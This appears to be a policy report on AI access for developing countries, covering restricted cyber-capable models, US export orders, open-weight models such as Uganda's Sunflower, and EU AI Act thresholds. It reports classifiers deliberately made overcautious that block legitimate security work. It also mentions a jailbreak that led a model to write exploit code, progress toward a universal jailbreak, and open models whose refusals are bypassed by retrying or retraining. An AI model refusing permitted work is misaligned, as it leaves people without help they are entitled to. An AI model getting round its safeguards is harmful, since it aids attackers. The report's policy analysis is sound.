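Repairs also protect only the people who install them. When a supplier publishes a repair, attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out where the flaw was. The Windows exploit that Mythos wrote in 31 minutes was for a flaw of this kind, which was already public. A hospital that takes three months to install updates may therefore be in more danger after the repair comes out than before. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Access to the model would not by itself give the hospital anyone to do that work.

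Developing countries have a lot to lose from cyberattacks. In a 2024 book, *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, the World Bank estimated that a developing country could raise its GDP per person by about 1.5% if it went from having among the most cyber incidents to among the fewest. Disclosed incidents had grown by about 21% a year worldwide over the previous decade, and by about 25% a year in Latin America and the Caribbean. These figures are rough because many victims never report attacks, and a country that starts requiring disclosure will seem to have more of them.

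### The US order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released its newest model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It used the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with safeguards that blocked dangerous requests. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

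Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight of the other models the company tried could write the same code. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer known for models that anyone can download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order cut ordinary users abroad off from a general-purpose model while attackers could still get the reported ability elsewhere.

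Still, the government had a reasonable argument for acting quickly, since it can restore a service after a few days but cannot undo an attack on a power grid. According to a Reuters story that the South China Morning Post ran as *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), officials worried that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might misuse the models. The argument for acting quickly supports a short suspension while experts test the jailbreak, but it gives less support to a rule based on nationality, which would have let an American criminal keep using the model while a Ghanaian nurse lost access.

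When users got the models back also depended on their country. On 26 June the government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5* reported that their foreign staff could use it too. A Nigerian engineer at an approved American company therefore had access, while a bank in Nigeria did not. Some Glasswing members had kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, according to Techzine. On 30 June the Commerce Department ended the licence requirement, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

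The interruption probably did little damage. Fable 5 had been public for only a few days, and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, observed that few institutions depended on either model. Foreign governments were more troubled that the interruption came without notice or a date for restoring access. Rieger (2026) reported in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* that Canada's government had received Mythos only that month. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". If one of America's closest allies could lose access overnight, a developing country with less influence in Washington can hardly count on keeping it.

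Anthropic could argue its case to American officials, but its foreign customers had nobody to appeal to, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of US agency actions. OpenAI was also affected. It limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the administration had approved one by one, according to The Next Web (2026). A hospital in Dhaka could meet all of a developer's requirements and still be waiting for US government approval.

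### Chips and China's draft controls

The United States had already tried ranking countries openly, in a rule on AI chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. Eighteen allies and partners, none of them developing countries, could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and about twenty other countries could buy almost none. Everyone else, including India, Brazil and all of Africa apart from a few embargoed states, was limited to roughly 50,000 advanced processors per country through 2027, unless they or their companies obtained special terms.

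The ceiling would hardly have mattered for Zambia, but India might have reached it, because its public pool alone was about three-quarters of the ceiling by early 2026. The rule would have most restricted the developing countries closest to training their own large models.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It went back to older rules, which require licences for China and a few dozen other countries but not for India or Brazil. It also negotiated large sales directly with governments such as those of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and in January 2026 it began to consider sales of some advanced chips to China case by case. Negotiating access this way suits countries with money to invest in America. The withdrawn rule's ceiling was unfavourable to India, but India could plan around it because it was fixed.

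China may soon have controls of its own. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not using it through a website or an API. It exempts technology that is already public, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. A Brazilian company that adapts Chinese models could keep the ones it has but might have to wait for Beijing's approval to get newer ones.

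### Designs for wider access

General release with safeguards is the simplest remedy, because nobody has to decide which countries to trust. Fable 5 works this way, using separate AI systems called classifiers to screen for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A teacher in Malawi would rarely notice the safeguards and gets the same service as a teacher in California.

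Specialists notice the restrictions more than other users do. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, so they block much legitimate security work. At launch they also diverted most biology and chemistry questions, so a Brazilian vaccine laboratory would have received the weaker model's answers to most of its questions. The safeguards are also imperfect. In a brief early test, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would open up a whole class of harmful uses. After the June order, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests.

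A developer can also share a model's results without giving access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning tool that runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers never give the model instructions, which makes the tool much harder to use for attacks. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, which developing countries use as much as anyone. However, the scanner was open only to customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan, and a person must approve every repair, so a district hospital with no engineers would benefit less than a bank with two good ones.

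Security researchers who need the model itself can ask Anthropic to verify them. An individual can apply for the lowest of three levels with an identity document, a description of the work and, in some cases, a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. This level covers analyzing malicious software and checking flaws, which is most of what a defender does. The price need not be prohibitive for professionals. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens, so a scan that read 50 million tokens of code and wrote 5 million would cost $600.

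The higher levels of access are for organisations, and the paperwork they require may exclude capable people. A small company that tests its clients' cybersecurity must have been registered for at least a year, employ two people with recognised certificates and show evidence of recent work. A new company in Lusaka could be very skilled and still meet none of these requirements. Anthropic has good reason to ask for them, because a fake company could do great harm with a model that writes cyberattacks. Donors could pay for the certificates, or Anthropic could accept a supervised practical test in their place, to reduce the obstacle without lowering the standard.

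Regional response teams look more promising for the smallest countries. Many governments already have a computer emergency response team, which warns organisations of attacks and helps them recover. A shared team could hold one account under strict security and scan the systems of banks, ministries and hospitals in several countries. A team serving the 16 members of the Southern African Development Community would cover around 400 million people, well above Anthropic's mark of 100 million. The June partners reportedly included the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which is something like a precedent. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

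Anthropic's rules nearly allow this now. An approved organisation can apply to run a "managed service", in which its own staff use the model and clients receive only finished work. The main danger is that some response teams belong to security ministries, which might use the model to break into the systems of a neighbouring country or an opposition party. A shared team would also be a tempting target, because it would hold a list of unrepaired flaws in several countries' systems. Member governments could lower both risks by putting the team under a joint board, logging every scan and requiring the system owner's written consent.

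None of these arrangements settles who hears complaints from applicants the developer has rejected. Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants from applicants. In October, an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* also listed reasons for refusal, including an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. The later version, which covers Mythos 5.2, omits that list. A rejected company in a country with weak courts may therefore never learn whether it was refused because of the country or because of a problem it could fix.

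A fairer procedure would give each rejected applicant the general reason, have someone who took no part in the first decision review the case, and publish approval rates by country. Full explanations could help a criminal write a better application, so only the reviewer would see the confidential details. In June, Anthropic asked the US government for a similar process, one that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A reviewer at Anthropic could not overturn an export order, so applicants abroad would also need the US government to adopt such a process.

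## Open-weight models and local development

A developer in Kampala can download an open-weight model without approval from its maker or the US government, and nobody can switch the copy off later. Downloading these models is the main way for developers with little money to build their own AI products, because someone else has already paid for the original training. Open weights worry safety researchers because criminals can get the same models just as freely.

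### From a download to a working product

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, has done every step of this work. Its Sunflower models translate and answer questions in most of Uganda's 40 or so languages. A senior official of the country's ICT ministry launched them in October 2025, according to *Uganda Launches AI Language Model That Beats ChatGPT at Local Languages* (Amonimo, 2025).

The developer first chooses a base model. The model must have a licence that allows changes and enough general knowledge to be worth adapting, and it must be small enough to run on affordable hardware. Sunbird chose the 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.

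The web held too little of the language data the team needed. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how they scanned out-of-print books, matched Bible translations in 28 languages verse by verse, and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station. They transcribed the shows with an adapted version of Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech model, and used one of Meta's open-weight translation models to produce extra text in the languages that had the least. After cleaning, they had about 750 million characters.

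The team then trained Qwen 3 further in three stages. They trained it first to predict the next piece of text in the new material, then on about 3,000 instructions with good responses. The last stage used pairs of better and worse answers, which made the model less likely to invent facts or get stuck repeating a word. The first stage took about 8 hours on eight Nvidia H200 processors for the larger model, and 6 hours on four for the smaller one. At an assumed rent of $4 per processor-hour, that stage would cost $256 and $96, excluding failed runs. The paper gives no budget, but the translators and the digitising probably cost far more than the processors. The Hewlett Foundation and IDRC, a Canadian development agency, funded the project.

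The developer can then shrink the model by storing each parameter less precisely, which is called quantisation. A parameter normally takes 16 bits, or two bytes, and a 4-bit version takes a quarter of that. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-32B* page mentions seven shrunken versions of the largest model. The memory figures below are the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each. They cover only the parameters, so a running model needs somewhat more memory.

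| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower-32B | 33 billion | 66 GB | 16.5 GB |
| Sunflower-14B | 15 billion | 30 GB | 7.5 GB |
| Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 18 GB | 4.5 GB |
| Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B | 5 billion | 10 GB | 2.5 GB |

The largest model needs a server processor at full size, but compressed to 4 bits per weight it could run on a good gaming card, and the smallest might run on a phone. Compressing a model usually makes it somewhat less accurate, so the developer has to test it again.

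Running a model can cost more than training it. A server processor with 80 GB of memory, the kind on which Sunbird timed its large speech model, would cost about $17,500 to run for a year at an assumed $2 an hour. A model that runs on a phone uses hardware the user has already paid for. In Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*, a developer at Crane AI Labs, which made a one-billion-parameter Swahili model from Google's Gemma, puts the cost of each use at "close to zero". Google is promoting its own product there, but the claim is reasonable because the developer has no server to pay for.

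A local model needs ongoing maintenance, which someone has to fund after the first grant runs out. Volunteers found that Sunflower missed slang, answered questions about things that did not exist, and sometimes replied in Acholi to a question in Dopadhola, a related language with less training text. Sunbird AI added training examples to correct such faults, and its *Sunflower-14B* page describes a later release with more training to reduce invented facts.

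### What Sunflower achieved, and the move to Gemma

For the main test, professional translators translated 100 English sentences into each of 31 languages. The chrF score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short strings of letters a machine translation shares with the translator's version. Averaged over translation into and out of English, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored 0.19 before Sunbird's training and 0.40 after. Sunflower scored highest in 24 of the 31 languages, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and other large commercial models.

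Sunflower-32B's lead was biggest in some of the languages that commercial developers have least reason to serve. It scored 0.45 on translation from Lugbara into English, while Gemini scored 0.25. Gemini did better on translation from Luganda and Swahili, which have far more speakers. On general-knowledge questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, Sunflower scored 42% and GPT-4o scored 65%. A clinic could reasonably use Sunflower to draft a Lugbara version of a leaflet for a speaker to check, but not to decide what the leaflet should recommend. The other models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so Sunflower's lead may not hold against today's models.

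Sunbird has used Gemma for newer work. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) gives practical reasons. Training one of the smaller Gemma models costs roughly as much as training Qwen 3, but the finished model runs on less compute and fits on a phone. It can learn speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read. The resulting model, which Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B* page calls a preview, covers 69 African languages.

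The change has so far brought wider reach, but nobody can yet tell whether translation has improved, because Sunbird used a different test from the one in 2025. Scores range from 0.77 for Afrikaans to 0.10 for Ikposo, a language of Togo. When transcribing speech, the model makes about 16 word errors per 100 words in Swahili and 50 in Luganda. Sunbird asks people not to build finished products on it yet.

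Sunbird AI still uses Qwen, and its list of published models includes a newer Sunflower built on Qwen 3.5. It can use both model families because its collection of text and recordings, the part that would be hardest to replace, can train any base model.

### Dependence on Chinese models

Qwen is the most popular base model by a wide margin. Constellation Research quotes a summer 2026 report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, which counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. By the autumn report, Qwen had more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Lambert and Brand (2026) say Chinese open models overtook American ones only in the summer of 2025. Generous licences have probably helped. 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) reports that over 80% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive terms.

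These counts exaggerate how much people build on Qwen, because a derivative can be a compressed copy or an abandoned experiment. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026) reports that 85.6% of all models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. The totals also include developers everywhere, so they do not measure dependence in developing countries. Even American organisations adapted or converted Chinese models to make most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that they released in the first seven months of 2026.

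Alibaba cannot take back Qwen 3, and a copy on a Ugandan server does not have to send any data to China. But a developer still depends on Alibaba for the next version. Alibaba could decide not to publish it, or China's proposed export controls could delay it. The developer's product would keep working but gradually fall behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared benchmark scores on 3 December. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a level that a closed model reached 93 days earlier. For the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. A developer who wanted the strongest open model would therefore fall about three months further behind by giving up Chinese models. Sunbird would lose less, because Gemma already meets many of its needs. Most users want small models anyway. Among Hugging Face models of known size, those with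 under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads.

### How far open models trail in general and in hacking

Other estimates of the general gap are close to Raschka's. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives an average of four months for January to May 2026, and Hugging Face's autumn report gives two to five months. All these estimates compare published models, and companies may have stronger unreleased ones. Public tests can also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

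The gap appears slightly larger in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports July 2026 results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months in 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, so it is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing. The two organisations use different tests, and AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders.

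A six-month gap gives defenders time to use closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A bank with a good security team can use that time, but a hospital that is slow to install updates benefits much less.

### The dispute over publishing weights

The case for restriction is that publication is permanent. AISI points out that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help much, because users can often train the refusals away. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, but complied when the testers tried again, without any retraining. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight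 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Opponents of restriction reply that it would mostly hurt the wrong people. *An Open Door*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports the argument that closed systems would not stop many of the worst actors but would shut out innovators without money, skills or infrastructure. The claim about innovators is convincing, since Sunbird, unlike Google, cannot train another model if it loses access to Qwen. The claim about the worst actors is weaker, because a barrier that a foreign intelligence agency can get round may still stop a less capable criminal.

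Defenders use open models too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests. A Zambian bank could do the same without asking anyone to verify its staff.

Much of this dispute is about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what is already possible. Suppose criminals would hack 100 hospitals next year with the tools they have, and 120 if a developer published a new model. The marginal risk is 20 hospitals. If a rival would publish an equally capable model three months later anyway, the first release adds only about three months of that harm, or five hospitals.

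Uren (2026) similarly argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting access to Anthropic's model achieves little once open models can do much the same. That was premature in June. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, and even a few months' delay has some value.

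Marginal risk can also mislead if people calculate it one release at a time. If ten releases in a row each raise the number of successful attacks by 5%, each one looks tolerable, but together they raise it by 63%. The baseline also matters. An open model can still add risk when an equally capable closed model is already available, because the open one will answer dangerous requests that the closed one mostly blocks.

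The benefits of a release also depend on what it adds to the models already available, and they differ among local developers. Sunbird would gain little from a trillion-parameter model that it could not afford to run, while a security team that cannot get access to a closed model might gain a great deal.

### Rules that might serve both aims

US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A ban by the United States alone would have done Uganda more harm than good. It could have cut off future versions of Gemma, leaving Sunbird more dependent on Chinese models such as Qwen, while attackers could still have downloaded GLM, which is also Chinese.

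A narrower rule would require the original developer to test a model before publishing it. The tests would have to cover the model as a criminal might use it, with its refusals trained away. Sunbird would then check only what it had changed, such as whether Sunflower translates medicine doses correctly into Lugbara. It should not have to repeat the hacking tests, because training on Ugandan talk shows is unlikely to make a model better at hacking. If every modified copy needed the full set of tests, most small developers would have to stop publishing.

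Z.ai has tried delayed release. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime, it would strengthen safeguards and give selected security partners access. The weights came out three weeks after the announcement, on 4 September, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models. A three-week wait would hardly matter to a local developer. Sunflower, for example, appeared about five months after Qwen 3's technical report.

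A delay also offers only modest protection, because it helps defenders repair flaws that exist now, but new ones keep appearing. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Defenders in developing countries would gain little from the delay unless some of them were among the selected partners.

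A stronger rule would forbid publishing only those models above a danger level, such as one that could take over a well-defended company network without human help. The rule would not affect Sunbird at first, because it works with models far smaller than the leading open ones. An Indian laboratory that wanted to adapt the strongest models would have to rent them and lose the privacy and permanence of having its own copy.

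The exemption for small models may not last. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a home computer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. The models that local developers use could therefore reach a fixed danger level within a few years. Regulators could raise the level as defences improve, but they should not raise it merely because a dangerous model is already public, or the most dangerous release would set the level. The rule would also work only if both American and Chinese developers obeyed it.

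All three rules work best if the main duties stay with the original developer, which knows how it trained the model and has the staff to test it. Governments could also require that developer to exclude instructions for making pathogens from the training data, publish its test results, and warn known users when someone finds a serious fault. Sunbird would remain responsible for its own data, its changes and the uses it recommends, though how far the law should hold it responsible is a separate question. Unlimited liability for whatever anyone does with a downloaded model would go too far, because Alibaba and Google could avoid it by not publishing their models.

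## National laws that scale duties to risk, size and regulators' capacity

If Uganda's Sunbird AI sold a medical version of its Sunflower model to a hospital in Belgium, the EU's AI Act would apply to it as it does to a Belgian company. Uganda's legislators might also borrow parts of the Act for their own law. Duties that a multinational can manage may be too much for a company of ten people, so many laws scale them to the danger of a use or the size of the developer. Few laws give as much weight to whether the regulator has enough staff to check compliance.

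### How EU law reaches other countries

Exporters have to comply with the EU's AI Act directly. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act covers every provider that sells into the EU, wherever it is based. A provider is a company that offers an AI system or model under its own name. If a firm in Nairobi ranked job applicants for a German employer, the Act would apply even if the software never left Kenya, because people in the EU would use the results.

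The duties depend on the use. The maker of a Kenyan crop-disease app would have almost none. The tool for ranking applicants would count as high-risk, so its maker would have to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, let people override the tool and appoint a representative in the EU. For most high-risk uses, the company may assess its own compliance, but AI in a medical device often also needs an outside assessor.

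Legislators also copy the Act. Vietnam's law takes many of its concepts from it, according to *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. Brazil's bill and South Africa's withdrawn draft policy likewise sort AI systems by risk. Copying saves drafting time, and a familiar structure helps local firms that also sell to Europe. But if a country copies a requirement for outside assessment, training the assessors still takes years.

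A global company may apply EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two. In 2018, Microsoft offered the main rights in the EU's data protection law to consumers worldwide. Something similar could happen with AI models, because the EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models describe each model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. Once a developer has written that description for EU customers, it has little reason to withhold it from customers in Uganda.

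Companies can also treat Europe separately. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models excluded companies based in the EU, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. Some of the AI Act's protections are also limited to Europe by design. For example, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents to EU authorities, but not to authorities in Kenya.

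### A timetable that Europe could not keep

The EU has already had to postpone the most demanding part of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the main rules for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on unacceptable uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
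| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have a supervised trial scheme |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and welfare benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
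| 2 August 2030 | Rules for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

The main cause was a lack of technical standards, which explain in detail how a company can meet the Act's general requirements. Authorities presume that a company following an official standard complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished. Member states were also late in setting up the bodies that would supervise and assess companies.

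Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. The delay is worrying even if the duties are right. If the EU, with its long-established standards bodies, could not get ready in two years, a poorer country that copies the duties on a similar schedule will probably end up with a law that companies can't follow and officials can't check.

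Small and medium-sized companies could already file simplified technical documentation, using a form that official assessors have to accept. The amendments also let "small mid-caps" use it. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), a guide from the trade association ACT, gives the limits for small mid-caps as 750 employees and €150 million in turnover.

Fines scale with size as well. For breaching most duties, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000. Small providers also get less paperwork, but the law still requires their products to be as safe as anyone else's.

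Another country could not simply copy these limits. A company with 700 employees and a turnover of €140 million is a small mid-cap in Europe but would be very large in Zambia, so a Zambian law with the same limits would give relief to nearly every firm there. Some of the relief also doesn't extend to exporters. The Act gives small firms priority in national trial schemes only if they have a registered office or branch in the EU, which most Kenyan start-ups lack.

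### What compliance costs a small firm

Suppose a law requires a $50,000 assessment for each high-risk system. One assessment would cost a company that earns $500,000 a year 10% of its revenue, but a company that earns $500 million only 0.01%. If the small company normally keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the assessment would use up the whole year's profit. The requirement could therefore push the small company out of the market and leave its customers to the large one.

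Estimates of compliance costs vary widely. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the European Commission a figure of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, which would be 5% to 8% of revenue for a company that earns €500,000. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected compliance and verification to cost a supplier about €9,000 to €14,500 for a system worth €170,000. A supporting study estimated that setting up a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had none. A maker of medical devices already has such a system and would only need to extend it, but a start-up might have to build one.

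These are all forecasts for Europe, not measurements of what companies spent. Converting them at the exchange rate would not give a reliable figure for Kenya, because much of the work is staff time, which costs less in Nairobi than in Munich, while a representative in Brussels or a German assessor will charge European prices. Vietnam could soon supply better evidence if its government asked companies what they had spent.

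The closest measured evidence concerns the EU's data protection law. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the departures probably benefited users, because those apps had been misusing their data. The study does not separate out developers in poorer countries, but it suggests that small firms' complaints about compliance are more than lobbying.

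A government can reduce the burden on small companies by paying part of the cost of the test, without making the test weaker. If a public fund covered $40,000 of the $50,000 assessment, the small company would spend 2% of its revenue instead of 10%, and its customers would get the same protection. But a poor country may have better uses for the money than subsidising checks on low-risk software.

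### Thresholds based on compute and revenue

Some duties apply to a model whatever its use, because a sufficiently capable one could help somebody make a weapon or attack a power grid. Regulators need a way to identify such models before they have tested them, and they often use training compute. The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. It then needs about four more per parameter to work out how each one should change. Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and for those N counts only the part in use.

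Further training of a 14-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 14 billion × 1 billion, or about 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is far below both EU compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

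The lower threshold covers quite small models. A one-billion-parameter model would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's examples, which PPC Land summarises, range from 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Models from India's laboratories fall mostly between the two thresholds. A 17-billion-parameter model, the size of BharatGen's, would pass 10²³ FLOP after about one trillion tokens. A 105-billion-parameter model, the size of Sarvam's largest, would need about 16 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, even if it used all its parameters for every token. If these laboratories offered their models in Europe, they would have to produce documentation but probably not run the full set of safety tests. Releasing a model under a genuinely free licence would excuse them from some of the documentation and from appointing an EU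 representative, but not from the copyright duties.

Compute is a useful threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and anyone who can afford 10²⁵ FLOP can afford to test the resulting model. But it is an imperfect measure of a model's ability, because developers keep learning to get more from the same amount. The European Commission can therefore classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not among the most capable.

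Many everyday harms don't depend on how much compute a system used. A model small enough to run on a laptop could tell a nurse that a dangerously ill patient can go home. The Robodebt scheme run by Australia's welfare agency raised around 470,000 false debts against benefit recipients without a large model, mainly by averaging their annual income. The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses cover such cases, however little compute went into the system. A country that copied only the Act's compute thresholds would leave its hospitals and welfare offices without these protections.

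Revenue thresholds spare start-ups, but a laboratory can train a dangerous model with investors' money before it has earned anything. Low revenue is therefore a poor reason to exempt the developer of a frontier model from testing it, though revenue is a sensible basis for setting fees, fines and the amount of paperwork.

### The duties of those who modify a model

Most local developers modify models rather than train them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, they need to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the AI Act, but the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

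Alibaba reported training Qwen 3, the base of the first Sunflower models, on about 36 trillion tokens. The table compares the limits that might matter with further training of Qwen 3's 14-billion-parameter version on one billion tokens.

| Quantity | FLOP | Multiple of the further training |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on one billion tokens | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| One third of 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | 400 |
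| General-purpose threshold | 10²³ | 1,200 |
| One third of the original training | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 12,000 |
| Original training | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 36,000 |
| Systemic-risk threshold | 10²⁵ | 119,000 |

The developer would need 12 trillion tokens to exceed the one-third limit. Sunbird's whole collection was far smaller, at about 750 million characters.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. This could matter for an emerging scientific power such as Brazil. Suppose a Brazilian company trained a 70-billion-parameter model further on 100 billion tokens of Portuguese, using 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. If it knew that the original had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, its limit would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than it used. If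 the original developer had kept the token count secret, the limit could fall to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the company would be over it. Base-model developers could prevent this by publishing their training compute.

The one-third rule is also a better measure of effort than of danger. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take very little compute, yet it may be the most dangerous change anyone makes. Adding a trillion tokens of Portuguese takes a lot of compute but may not make the model any more dangerous. The rule rightly excludes Sunbird, but regulators need another way to deal with someone who publishes a version of a model that will help anyone attack a hospital.

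Changing a system's purpose can bring much heavier duties than retraining it. If a Kenyan start-up turned a general chatbot into a tool that ranked job applicants for German employers, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it had changed only the chatbot's instructions. The European Union clarified in 2026 that such a firm can expect the chatbot's original provider to supply technical documentation, a list of known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A small firm modifying a system usually cannot produce these itself.

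An original provider owes none of this help, however, if it has clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. That is fair to a company that never meant its chatbot to judge job applicants. But a cautious provider could put such a statement in every licence, leaving the Kenyan start-up with all the duties of a provider but without the information it needs to carry them out.

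### India, Brazil, Vietnam and South Africa

The four countries have chosen very different amounts of law. Only Vietnam has a comprehensive AI law in force.

| Country | Status in late 2026 | Who has duties | Relief for small developers | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Non-binding guidelines since November 2025 | Whoever existing laws already bind | No AI licence, proposed trial schemes | Ministries and sector regulators |
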